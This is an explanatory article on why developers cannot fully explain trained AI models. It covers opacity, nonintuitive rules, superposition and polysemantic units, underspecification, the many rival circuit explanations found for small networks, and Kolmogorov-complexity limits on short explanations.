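# The explainability problem: why AI developers cannot fully explain what their systems do

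## What the explainability problem is

The explainability problem is the difficulty of saying why an artificial intelligence (AI) system gives a particular output for a particular input. For example, someone may ask why a lender's system turned down an application, or why a hospital's system marked a patient as high-risk. For many such systems, the people who built them cannot fully answer, and for a large trained system there may be nobody who can.

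Deep Patient, a program that searches hundreds of thousands of medical records for patterns, is a well-known example. Big Medium's *The Dark Secret at the Heart of AI*, a summary of an article by the journalist Will Knight, reports that the program anticipated psychiatric disorders such as schizophrenia surprisingly well. Schizophrenia is notoriously hard for doctors to predict, and the project's leader, Joel Dudley, did not know how the program did it. Skeete's *The ‘AI problem’* quotes Dudley from Knight's 2017 reporting: "We can build these models, but we don't know how they work." Knight was concerned that doctors acting on a prediction would want to know the rationale for it, if only to be reassured that it is accurate.

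Developers can read every number inside such a system, but they can't explain what the numbers mean together. People often call these systems black boxes, which is slightly misleading because it suggests that the contents are hidden.

How hard a system is to explain depends on its size and on the method used to build it. Neural networks are models built from layers of simple connected units. Skeete quotes Tommi Jaakkola, a professor at MIT, as saying that someone might understand a very small one, but that a network with thousands of units per layer and perhaps hundreds of layers becomes "quite un-understandable". *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, from the AI risk research group the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that some kinds of machine learning are more transparent than others. A short decision tree, for example, is a chain of yes-or-no questions that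 a computer has derived from data, and anyone can read it.

### Programs that people write and programs that training produces

For most of the history of computing, a program did what somebody had written down. Ada Lovelace, who collaborated with Charles Babbage on a design for a mechanical computer called the Analytical Engine, gave the classic statement of this in 1843, when she wrote that the machine "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform" (quoted in Cristianini, *Second Article on New Scientist*). If that holds, at least the person who gave the orders can explain every output.

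IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, still fits Lovelace's description fairly well. It searched enormous numbers of possible continuations, scored the resulting positions, and played the move that led to the best score it could force. The scoring formula, or evaluation function, had about 8,000 features, including king safety and rook placement. Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, who built the machine, reported in 2002 that they had created or tuned the large majority of the features and their weights by hand. So somebody on the team could have explained why the formula rewarded a rook on an open file. A rook there can attack the length of the board, and a person put the bonus in for that reason.

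To build a trained model, developers still write code, but the code sets up a calculation with some numbers left blank, and training fills them in. These numbers, called parameters or weights, determine which output the model gives for each possible input. The full correspondence between inputs and outputs is called the model's input-output mapping.

The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan use lending as their example. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2015), in *We Built Them, But We Don't Understand Them*, imagine a system that learns from millions of past loan applications, all encoded in the same way. With a neural network the training would go roughly like this:

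1. The parameters start at arbitrary values, so the first outputs are worthless.
2. The training program runs a past application through the model and compares the output with what actually happened to the loan.
3. A formula called the training objective turns the gap between the two into a single number, the error *E*.
4. For each parameter *w*, the program works out how fast *E* would rise if *w* rose slightly (this rate is written ∂*E*/∂*w*) and moves *w* a small step the other way: new *w* = old *w* − *η* × ∂*E*/∂*w*, where *η* sets the size of the step.
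5. The program repeats this over the whole set of applications, usually many times, until the error stops falling by much.

A developer chooses the training objective and the step size, but nobody chooses the final values of the model's parameters, which follow from those two choices, the starting values and the data.

This way of making software has spread far beyond lending. The University of Bath's *To understand AI's problems look at the shortcuts taken to create it* describes the spread as a series of shortcuts. Developers adopted statistical algorithms that learn from data in one domain after another. Creating the data specially would have cost too much, so they harvested it from the web. To find out what users wanted, they observed users' behaviour and inferred what those users might click on. According to the essay, all online translation, recommendation and question-answering tools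 are built this way.

At the end of training the developers know a good deal:

- the architecture, meaning the arrangement of additions, multiplications and other operations that the model carries out;
- the data, at least in the sense that they hold the files (nobody reads a million loan applications, let alone a large part of the web);
- the training objective;
- the value of every parameter, which they could print out if they had enough paper.

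Developers can also rerun the calculation for one applicant, get the same refusal and record every intermediate number, but they still can't say why the application was refused. The University of Bath essay describes the difficulty as being unable to inspect a machine's inner workings. That is often true for the public, but developers can inspect those workings at length and still understand little more about the decision.

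### Understanding each step and understanding the whole

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's essay is about this gap. They write that programmers understand each step because they wrote the program. But a machine takes billions of these steps, and the resulting behaviour (a chess move, a film recommendation, a car steering through a bend) is not evident from the program's architecture.

Most of the steps in a neural network are multiplications and additions, each simple enough for a schoolchild to check. Checking them all would confirm that the computer did the arithmetic correctly, but it would not answer the applicant's question.

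Training reduces a system's error by whatever means the data allow, and nothing in it makes the system reason as a person would. Kleinberg and Mullainathan think people easily overlook this because developers have designed these machines to do human jobs. If a system makes much the same loan decisions as a loan officer, people naturally assume that it reasons like one.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan also suggest that these are perhaps the first machines people have built without understanding them. That is probably too strong. According to an essay in Eurozine, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum devoted a chapter of *Computer Power and Human Reason* to "incomprehensible programs" in 1976, and people had written every line of those. Teams of programmers had usually assembled them over many years, and most of the original programmers had left by the time the systems came into use. Programs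 have grown since then, and the Eurozine essay puts the Firefox browser at about ten million lines and Google's code at roughly two billion. Even Deep Blue, with its hand-tuned formula, scored far more positions before each move than anyone could review afterwards, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan themselves list chess moves among the behaviours that the program's architecture does not make evident.

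So people can also fail to understand a written program, but whether they fail in the same way is less clear. An example from Amazon's warehouses helps to show why. *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher's philosophical paper on government by algorithm, describes the "chaotic storage" system that Amazon adopted in some of its large warehouses. People left to stock the shelves themselves would put books with books and furniture with furniture. Amazon's algorithm tags each arriving item with a barcode and assigns it to any free shelf space, so very different products end up side by side and workers need a computer-plotted route to collect an order. Everybody understands that the purpose is efficiency, but no human could keep track of the barcodes and the free space.

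Danaher uses the warehouse as a mild example of a system that people can no longer understand. Nobody can grasp the state of the whole warehouse, but each placement has a simple and complete explanation. A particular kettle sits next to a particular novel because there was room on that shelf when the kettle arrived. With a large trained model, people may be unable to explain either the system as a whole or a single output.

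Something similar is true of Weizenbaum's sprawling programs. Somebody had a reason for most of the lines, and a patient investigator can often work it out. Danaher warns that taking apart a modern system of layered algorithms would be extremely slow and laborious for one person, even if it were possible, but this objection is largely about time and effort. A parameter set by training is different because no programmer had a reason for its value that an investigator could find. It has that value because, together with the values of all the other parameters, it reduced the error.

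### Secrecy, lack of skill and machine learning itself

A system is opaque to someone who cannot know or understand how it works. Opacity has several causes, which arguments about AI often fail to distinguish. Jenna Burrell, who studies the social side of computing, separated three in a 2016 article, *How the Machine 'Thinks'*. A company or a state may keep a system secret. The code may be open to inspection, but most people lack the skill to read it. Or the opacity may come from how machine learning itself works at the scale that makes it useful.

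Secrecy can hide how software works even when no AI is involved. Skeete describes the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015, which involved a diesel engine control unit made by the supplier Bosch. The unit's software used the time elapsed, the distance travelled and the angle of the steering wheel to detect whether an emissions test was under way. If it found no sign of a test, it disabled the emission controls, and on the road the cars gave off up to 40 times more nitrogen oxides than Volkswagen's stated test results. Regulators had little chance of discovering this by testing cars, though the engineers could have explained it briefly. Outsiders could explain it too once researchers got full access to the unit, with help from car enthusiasts who modify engine settings to improve performance.

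Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* (2016) reports that Dmitry Malioutov, a research scientist at IBM, built a model for a large insurance corporation but could not explain it to the client "because they didn't have the training in machine learning". The article suggests that such training probably would not have helped.

Together, the two cases suggest a rough test. If outsiders can explain a system's outputs once they have its code, parameters and data, the obstacle was secrecy. If they can do so only after they also learn machine learning, they lacked training too. Any opacity that remains comes from machine learning itself, and this is the explainability problem proper. It is the only kind of opacity that developers share, since they already have access to the system and as much training as anyone.

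Burrell illustrates the problem with a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits. A person explaining how a 7 differs from a 1 would describe a horizontal bar and a slanting line. The network's inner units instead combine pixels in patterns that match no stroke a person would name, yet the network identifies the digits correctly. Burrell attributes this to a mismatch between mathematical optimisation, which works across a great many dimensions at once, and the scale and style of human reasoning. Engineers had encountered the same problem earlier. MIRI quotes Kurd, who wrote in 2005 that a neural network's behaviour is "scattered across its weights and links with little meaning to an observer", and that this impeded the use of such networks where safety was critical.

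Danaher's list of causes differs slightly from Burrell's. Both include secrecy and machine learning, but Danaher's third cause is layering. Developers add each new algorithm to older ones written by other teams, and the useful output comes from all of them interacting. This is the same trouble Weizenbaum described, and it compounds the explainability problem. A refusal may depend on a score that a different model computed from data that a third model cleaned. Danaher also distinguishes opacity from what the paper calls hiddenness, the worry that organisations covertly gather and use people's data. Hiddenness is a privacy concern, and it had attracted far more debate when Danaher was writing.

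In practice, secrecy and inherent difficulty may both make the same product hard to explain. Skeete says that owners of machine-learning code often keep it undisclosed and that the code is fundamentally difficult, even impossible, to understand. Skeete adds that obscurity and secrecy protect businesses from open disapproval and make it harder to see where human judgment came in. So when a company says that nobody can explain its system, it is fair to ask how much of the difficulty would remain if outsiders could examine it.

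### Rules that people can follow but that make no sense

People may be dissatisfied even when the model is public, its rules are short enough to read and the audience is competent. Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas distinguish inscrutability from nonintuitiveness in their 2018 law review article *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*. A model is inscrutable when its rules are so numerous, complex and interdependent that nobody can follow them. It is nonintuitive when people can follow the rules but cannot see why they should be relevant.

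A lender's entire trained model could be a single rule that refuses any application made between two and four in the morning. A rejected applicant could learn exactly why they were refused, and that applying at another time would have changed the decision. But the rule doesn't explain why the hour of an application would have anything to do with repaying a loan. People who fill in loan forms at three in the morning may be in some sort of trouble, or the pattern may be an accident of the data. Further study of the model won't settle which, because the model contains only the correlation. Selbst and Barocas conclude that people who want to judge a rule like this need to know how and why the developers built the model as they did, as well as what it computes.

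Strictly speaking, the lender with the one odd rule does not have an explainability problem, because its developers can say why the output occurred. They just can't justify it yet. The two problems are easy to confuse, since people may say "that makes no sense" about either, but they need different remedies. Simplifying an inscrutable model may make it understandable and still leave a nonintuitive rule in place. Similarly, a method that always produces sensible-sounding reasons will give wrong explanations when the model relies on correlations that don't sound sensible.

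Large models can have both problems at once. *Non-Asimov Explanations Regulating AI through Transparency* (2021), a paper on AI and the law, considers what would happen if someone reverse-engineered a set of rules that approximated an AI's decisions. A rule for images might begin with "if the pixel at a given position has a colour value greater than *N*". Anyone can apply a rule like that, but it conveys nothing to a human reader, and a realistic image classifier would presumably need a vast number of them.

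### What counts as an explanation, and for whom

An explanation here means an account of why an output occurred that a stated audience can understand and that would tell them what would have changed it. The definition includes that last part because people use explanations to decide what to do differently. Kleinberg and Mullainathan imagine a consumer whose application was refused and who asks what to change in next year's application to improve the odds. Without a simple account of the decision, there tends to be no good answer, and the best available advice is to try to make the next application look more like the ones that succeeded.

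The consumer's question is about one output, but two other people in the example ask about the input-output mapping as a whole, including inputs no one has tried yet. An executive points out that the algorithm does very well on loans in the United Kingdom and asks whether it will do well in Brazil. A data scientist asks what new information about consumers would improve it.

Developers can sometimes explain a single decision without being able to explain the whole model, or the reverse. A decision tree with ten thousand end points is too big for anyone to hold in mind. But if the tree is evenly balanced, each application passes through only about fourteen yes-or-no questions (fourteen doublings make a little over sixteen thousand), and those questions and their answers completely explain a refusal. Conversely, a bank may know that its model generally favours higher incomes but be unable to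 say why it turned down one particular high earner.

Understanding the whole model matters most when conditions change. Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe trained systems as having a narrow comfort zone that is hard to characterise and easy to leave. The lending model, for example, quickly starts to fail when it is moved from millions of small consumer loans to a few thousand complicated businesses. Someone who understood the whole mapping could say where the zone ends, which an explanation of a single refusal would not reveal. Neither kind of understanding is the same as being able to predict what a system will do, so the lawyer Andrew Tutt defines explainability and predictability separately.

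Whether a system can be explained also depends on the audience. *Non-Asimov Explanations* observes that a developer might well be able to explain to another developer how and why a system reaches its decisions, while "that explanation tells the user of the AI nothing". For the user, the system is still effectively a black box. Danaher notices the same problem in the research literature, where "interpretable" tends to mean interpretable by suitably trained peers. That standard is too low for a citizen who has to live with a decision or a regulator who has to act on one.

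*Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) turns this into a procedure. The people responsible for a system should first work out the context, including who will receive the explanation, how the system operates, how much harm it could do and what the law requires. They should next look at the available technical tools, and only then choose the form of explanation. In the example of the refused loan, the applicant, the bank's engineer and a court could all ask "why", but an answer that satisfied one could be useless to the others. The applicant wants to know what to change. The engineer wants to know whether something is broken, and could use a page of figures that the applicant wouldn't understand. A court might want to know only whether the applicant's race made any difference.

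How much detail an explanation needs depends on who it is for. Danaher considers an algorithm that picks out likely tax evaders, and argues that the public needs to know more than roughly what it does. Because the state is using coercive power on these people, Danaher argues, respecting them as moral equals requires letting them scrutinise the factors behind the decision, though not in extremely fine detail. Kleinberg and Mullainathan write that people might never understand step by step what their automated systems are doing, and that this may be acceptable as long as they develop a robust sense of when to trust the recommendations. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because they discuss different people. A bank deciding how far to rely on a model can learn a lot from a record of where the model succeeds and fails, but a person whom the tax authority has singled out needs to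 know the reasons for their own case, which the system's record with other people doesn't provide.

A common reply is that people are opaque too. Experienced loan officers go by feel, and when asked to explain a decision, they may give reasons that had little to do with it. Danaher partly agrees, noting that human experts "may know more than they can tell" and that rule by experts can therefore be just as hard for the public to follow. He claims only that the risk may be higher with algorithms, which seems fair. The comparison shows that demanding complete explanations of AI decisions would be stricter than anything people ask of each other, but not that AI's opacity is harmless, particularly where one model replaces thousands of loan officers and any fault in it affects every applicant.

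The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy takes the most pessimistic view. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues that advanced AI systems would be unable to explain some of their decisions accurately, and that people would not understand some of the explanations the systems could give. Yampolskiy calls these impossibility results, but they cover only some decisions and some explanations. A system could be subject to both limits and still be explicable in most of the cases that people care about, or in hardly any. The distinction is still useful because it separates inaccurate explanations from accurate ones that their audience cannot understand. Developers already have an explanation of the second kind for every output their models produce, namely the full calculation with all its parameters.

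## Why reading the parameters does not explain the output

As Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* describes, each unit in a neural network uses a simple rule to combine the numbers it receives from the layer below, then passes the result up. The bottom layer takes in data such as the pixels of a picture, and the top layer gives an answer such as "cat" or "dog".

A unit usually multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a threshold to the total. In many networks, the unit passes on the total if it is above zero and passes on zero otherwise. With two inputs, the output is *h* = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*), where training has set the two weights and the constant *b*.

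A first-layer unit in a lending model might compute max(0, 2 × income − 3 × debt − 1), with both amounts suitably scaled. A person can understand this rule, which outputs more than zero only when income is well above debt. A second-layer unit adds up the outputs of perhaps a hundred such units, some with positive weights and some with negative ones. Its inputs are mixtures of quantities like income and debt, and these mixtures have no names, so this is usually the point where a person can no longer read a reason from the formula.

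Without the thresholds, a reader could reduce the network to one weight for income and one for debt, however many layers it had, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. With thresholds, some units pass on zero and drop out of the calculation, and which units drop out varies between applicants. A hundred units allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, or about 10³⁰. The network still reduces to a single weighted sum for any one applicant, but that sum may not hold for the next.

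### Two networks that pass the same test

Suppose the task is to output 1 when exactly one of two switches is on, and 0 otherwise. Logicians call this XOR, or "exclusive or". Here are two networks that do it, each with two hidden units (units between the input and the output):

- **Network A:** *h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂), *h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1), output = *h*₁ − 2*h*₂
- **Network B:** *h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂), *h*₂ = max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁), output = *h*₁ + *h*₂

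Two switches have only four possible settings, so a tester can try them all. The test does not include the setting in the last row of the table.

| Input (*x*₁, *x*₂) | A: *h*₁ | A: *h*₂ | A: output | B: *h*₁ | B: *h*₂ | B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
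| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 | **0** |

Both networks give the correct output in every case, but they work differently. Network A adds the inputs. Its output rises with the total until the total reaches 1, then falls, because *h*₂ becomes active and the network subtracts twice its value. Network B takes the difference between the inputs and ignores which is larger. So when both switches are on, A gives 0 because the total is too high, and B gives 0 because the inputs are equal.

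If the switches are replaced with dimmers and both are set to half, A gives 1 and B gives 0. Neither output is wrong, since the task didn't cover half settings. But an explanation should let people work out what would have changed the output, and the explanations for A and B differ on this. Turning both dimmers down from fully on to half changes A's output but not B's.

More testing might not reveal this. For inputs between 0 and 1, A's output exceeds B's by twice the smallest of *x*₁, *x*₂, 1 − *x*₁ and 1 − *x*₂. The two outputs are therefore equal whenever either dimmer is fully on or fully off, and a tester could try a million such settings without finding a difference.

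Anyone can read the parameters of networks this small and see that A adds and B subtracts, but the same kind of reading fails in a large network.

### Size and interaction

The obvious obstacle is size. AlexNet, a network that labels photographs, has over 60 million weights. The computer scientist Jason Yosinski told Nautilus in 2016 that to claim some understanding of the network, "you'd have to have some understanding of these 60 million numbers". A person who read one weight per second without sleeping would finish in just under two years. AlexNet is tiny by current standards. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) examines openly available language models with up to 70 billion parameters, which the same person would need about 2,200 years to read, and mentions models ten times larger.

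Size alone doesn't make a network's parameters hard to interpret. A national telephone directory holds tens of millions of numbers, but each entry makes sense without the others. The brain doesn't store a phone number that way, as the machine-learning researcher Pierre Baldi pointed out to Scientific American. The first digit is probably spread over a bunch of connections between neurons, and a trained network spreads what it has learned in much the same way.

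The weight of −2 on *h*₂ in Network A illustrates this. For three of the four switch settings it has no effect, because *h*₂ is zero. For the fourth, when both switches are on, it lowers the output from 2 to 0. If somebody changed the constant in *h*₂ from −1 to −5, the weight would have no effect for any input in the range. It cancels the output when both switches are on only because of the values of the other parameters.

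The parameter values are partly arbitrary. Multiplying both weights going into *h*₁ by 10 and dividing the weight coming out of it by 10 gives *h*₁ = max(0, 10*x*₁ + 10*x*₂) and an output of 0.1*h*₁ − 2*h*₂. This changes three parameters but leaves the output the same for every possible input. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) makes a more general version of this point about the lists of numbers that stand for words in a language model. Scrambling the dimensions of those lists with a random linear transformation and undoing the scrambling in the next set of weights would produce a model that behaves identically, but in which each dimension means something completely different.

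In an early case, a developer explained a neural network's behavior by testing it rather than by reading its weights. In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was training a network to steer a Humvee when the vehicle approached a bridge and suddenly swerved. According to Scientific American, he found the cause only by extensively testing how the network responded to different images. The network had been using the grass at the roadside to determine the direction of the road, and this method failed at the bridge.

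### Units that respond to several unrelated things

Even if single weights have no meaning of their own, some single units do. Yosinski found a unit that seemed to respond to faces, and researchers have found units in image models that detect curves. A researcher who knew what every unit responded to could at least read each weight as a link between two known things.

Many units respond to several unrelated features, where a feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French". Researchers call these units polysemantic, and Elhage and colleagues report that in large language models it seems rare for a unit to correspond to one clean feature. Suppose one unit responds to five unrelated features and feeds another that responds to four. The single weight between them then takes part in twenty possible influences, and researchers cannot tell from its value which of them matter.

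The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, according to which networks store more features than they have units. Each feature is represented by a direction, meaning a pattern across many units, rather than by a single unit. A space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Because these directions overlap slightly, features interfere with one another, so when one is present, others look slightly present too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, adds that superposition works best for rare features, because they seldom occur together and most of the possible interference never happens.

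The simplest case stores two features in one number, *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, and recovers them as max(0, *h*) and max(0, −*h*), which are also the two hidden units of Network B. If only the first feature is present, at strength 0.8, then *h* is 0.8 and the recovered values are 0.8 and 0. If both are present at 0.8, then *h* is 0 and both recovered values are 0. But if each feature appears independently in one input out of ten, both appear together in only one out of a hundred. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that as the features become rarer, this method recovers both almost perfectly, whereas any method without a threshold, here the max(0, ·) step, leaves at least half of each feature's variation unexplained.

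Elhage and colleagues showed that training can find such arrangements by itself. They generated artificial data, so that they knew what the features were, and trained small networks to squeeze the features into fewer dimensions and then rebuild them. In symbols, *h* = *Wx* and *x*′ = max(0, *W*ᵀ*h* + *b*), with errors on important features counting for more. They then varied how often each feature was absent. With five features and two dimensions:

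- When all the features were always present, the two most important got a dimension each and the network dropped the other three.
- When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs pointing in opposite directions, and dropped the fifth.
- When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Networks with 20 features in 5 dimensions and networks with 80 features in 20 dimensions behaved similarly. Networks without the threshold never stored more features than they had dimensions.

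A further experiment tested whether networks can also calculate with features that they store this way. The networks had to output the absolute value of each of 100 features, using 40 hidden units. The ordinary method needs two units per feature, since |*x*| = max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*), so 40 units would cover only 20 features. Each unit served a single feature when the features were always present, but every unit served a mixture of features when each was present only once in a thousand inputs.

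These were toy models, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". In 2025, Liu and colleagues supplied some of the missing evidence by studying the output layer of four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with sizes from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. A language model has to represent more than 50,000 tokens (words and pieces of words) in a space of at most a few thousand dimensions. If it packs the tokens' directions in efficiently, the average squared overlap between them should shrink in proportion to 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of dimensions. The overlap they measured roughly followed this pattern.

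Liu and colleagues also found that among toy models of the same width, those with more superposition made smaller errors. They therefore propose that developers encourage superposition so that smaller models can match larger ones. This suggests that making models more accurate also pushes them towards units that mix several features, which makes the parameters harder to read.

It is less certain how much superposition occurs in the middle of a large model. Shi and colleagues point out that the 2025 measurements cover only the output layer and treat each token as one feature. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) says that superposition in large language models "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact". Units can also become polysemantic for other reasons. A model might store its features at right angles but along axes that don't line up with the units, and polysemantic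 units also appear in models with spare capacity. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

Some of the apparent mixing may come from words with more than one meaning. If a unit responds to both "river bank" and "financial bank", standard measures count it as storing two concepts. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found that most of the units shared between two senses of a word encode the word itself, before the model has distinguished between those senses, and that only a small remainder looked like real superposition.

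Researchers also disagree about when networks calculate in superposition, a dispute that Shi and colleagues recount. In 2025 Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 hidden units that seemed to compute functions of more than 50 features. Bhagat and colleagues showed in 2026 that this advantage disappeared once they removed an extra mixing term accidentally introduced by the set-up. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then ran a version without that term, using 100 features. The network handled half of the features and ignored the rest when training penalised the square of each error. They then penalised the fourth power, which punishes large errors much more heavily, and found that each feature used 5 to 7 of the 50 units and each unit served 10 to 12 features. The choice of training penalty can therefore determine whether units share work across features.

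The cause of the mixing affects how researchers can undo it more than how hard the model is to read. If the axes are only rotated, researchers need to find a better set, with no more axes than there are units. If the features are superposed, there are more features than units, so researchers must estimate how many to look for as well as separate them, and current methods do this only partly.

### Training that rewards only the output

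Ordinary training does not favor networks that people can understand, because equally accurate networks score the same whether or not anyone can follow their workings.

Nautilus describes a circuit that Adrian Thompson of Sussex University used software to design in 1996 to tell two audio tones apart. The software rearranged the components over thousands of rounds until the circuit did this almost perfectly. The final layout used fewer components than an engineer would have, and several of them were not connected to the rest, yet the circuit stopped working properly without them. After several experiments, Thompson worked out that the circuit relied on faint electromagnetic interference between neighbouring parts. When he copied the layout to another batch of components, it failed completely.

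The comparison isn't exact, because a wiring diagram would have left out the interference, whereas a network's parameters leave nothing out. But the software network that researchers at Virginia Tech studied in 2016 reached its answers in a similarly odd way. When they asked it whether the window in a picture had drapes, it looked first at the bottom of the picture and stopped if it found a bed. In its training data, windows with drapes were apparently in bedrooms, so looking for a bed was a good way to get the right answer.

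Training may also leave open which of many workable methods a network ends up using. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. Models from identical training can then have different faults. They distinguish this from a flaw in the data, as with a skin-cancer model that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. Any accurate model trained on those pictures would probably do the same.

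D'Amour and colleagues begin with a standard model of an epidemic. It has two parameters, the transmission rate *β* and the number of days *D* for which a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at a rate of *β* − 1/*D*, so early data determine only that difference. For example, *β* = 0.3 with *D* = 10 gives 0.2 per day, and so does *β* = 0.7 with *D* = 2. Both pairs fit the first weeks equally well, but by the usual formula the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once and the second with under 5%. Each parameter stands for something measurable, so a doctor who knows how long patients stay infectious can rule out one of the pairs, but nobody can do that with the weights of an image classifier.

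The main experiments used realistic systems. The researchers trained the same model many times, changing only the random seed, the number that sets arbitrary choices such as the starting values of the parameters. They checked that the resulting models scored about the same on an ordinary test, then ran "stress tests" that simulated conditions that might arise in use.

| Models | Ordinary test | Stress test |
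|---|---|---|
| 50 image classifiers (ResNet-50) | 75.9% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Heavily pixelated pictures: 19.7% correct on average, standard deviation 2.4 points |
| 100 versions of the language model BERT, working out whom a pronoun refers to | 96.0% to 96.5% correct | Correlation between the model's gender associations for jobs and US employment figures: 0.26 to 0.51 |
| 100 versions of BERT, judging whether two sentences mean the same | Correlation with human scores: 0.87 to 0.90 | The same correlation with employment figures: 0.3 to 0.7 |

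Scores on the ordinary test gave little idea of which copies would do well on the stress tests. Even on the ordinary pictures, pairs of image classifiers disagreed about 16% of the time on average, despite nearly identical scores. On pictures of familiar objects in unusual settings, they disagreed about half the time.

Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera not used in their training data than on the ordinary test. Another experiment examined whether a model that predicts acute kidney injury relied on patients' physical condition or on hospital routine, such as the time of day when staff ordered a blood test. Using hospital records from 703,782 patients, the researchers trained fifteen versions with similar overall scores (five seeds for each of three designs). They found that how far a version relied on hospital routine depended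 on arbitrary choices in training.

The researchers used these tests as a proxy for deployment and did not study the models in actual use. D'Amour and colleagues recommend that developers add stress tests of their own. These should catch many of the problems, but only under conditions that somebody has thought to test. For example, the tester with the two switches had no particular reason to think of dimmers.

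### Several explanations for one network

Underspecification concerns many models with the same test score. More recently, researchers have asked whether a single network has only one explanation when all its parameters are known. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, went back to the XOR task and trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each. The network was small enough for them to list every circuit, meaning every part of the network that might perform the task by itself.

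In a network that computes XOR, researchers found 85 circuits that each gave the right answer every time. They then tried to read the units in each circuit as simple logical operations, such as "and" and "or", and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 altogether. They also started with two possible methods of computing XOR and searched for places where the network might be carrying them out. Both methods fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 places. Most of these explanations were incompatible with one another.

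As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. But networks that had to learn several logical tasks at once had significantly fewer interpretations, at least up to four tasks. Large models learn many tasks, so their workings may be less ambiguous than those of a small network trained on one. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't always resolve the ambiguity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a network with two equally minimal explanations that are mirror images of each other.

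In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same thing in real but fairly small language models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by giving D after A B C D … A B C. The researchers extracted 75 circuits, varying only how common the tokens were. The circuits looked different, but the connections specific to one circuit also worked for the other kinds of token, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. A researcher who saw only the differences between the circuits might easily have concluded that the models process rare and common words differently.

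So some of the rival explanations may describe the same mechanism in different ways, which makes the numbers from the XOR network less alarming. It also means that a researcher who finds one circuit can't assume it is the only explanation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices on which analysts could reasonably differ, and found that evidence from circuits did not hold up when those choices changed.

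Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that none of this matters as long as an explanation predicts what the network does and helps people control it. For inputs like those already tested, that seems right. Someone who only uses the two switches can believe that Network A takes a difference and never make a wrong prediction about its output.

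## Whether an explanation can be both short and accurate

A short explanation of a large model might be wrong only for inputs that nobody uses, like the mistaken explanation of Network A, or it might be wrong for inputs that matter. If the model is complex enough, a short explanation must be wrong for at least one input. The proof comes from algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how long a description of something has to be.

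### The shortest program that computes a model

The Kolmogorov complexity of a function *f*, written *K*(*f*), is the length in bits of the shortest program that gives the correct output of *f* for every input. Switching programming languages changes this length by at most a fixed amount, because a program in one language can run in another with a translator added, and the same translator works for every program.

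A lender's model might take the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions and approve or refuse the loan. There are 2²⁰ possible applications, a little over a million, so a program could store every decision in a table of about a million bits. But if the model approves exactly the applicants who answered yes to question 3, one line of code gives the same decisions, so *K*(*f*), the length of the shortest program that computes them, is tiny.

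Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a second function *g*, simple enough for people to follow, that approximates *f*. If *K*(*g*) is lower than *K*(*f*), the two must disagree on at least one input:

1. Suppose that *g* gives the same output as *f* for every input.
2. Then the shortest program for *g* also computes *f*, so *f* has a program of length *K*(*g*).
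3. *K*(*f*) is the length of the shortest program for *f*, so *K*(*f*) is at most *K*(*g*). This contradicts the assumption that *K*(*g*) is lower.

### How the error falls as explanations get longer

Rao also defines a function that gives the smallest possible error for an explanation of a given length. For a model *f* and a limit of *k* bits, it is *ε*(*k*) = min *E*(*f*, *g*) over all *g* with *K*(*g*) ≤ *k*. The error *E* can be the average or worst-case disagreement between *f* and *g*. *ε*(*k*) never rises as *k* grows, and it reaches zero when *k* equals *K*(*f*).

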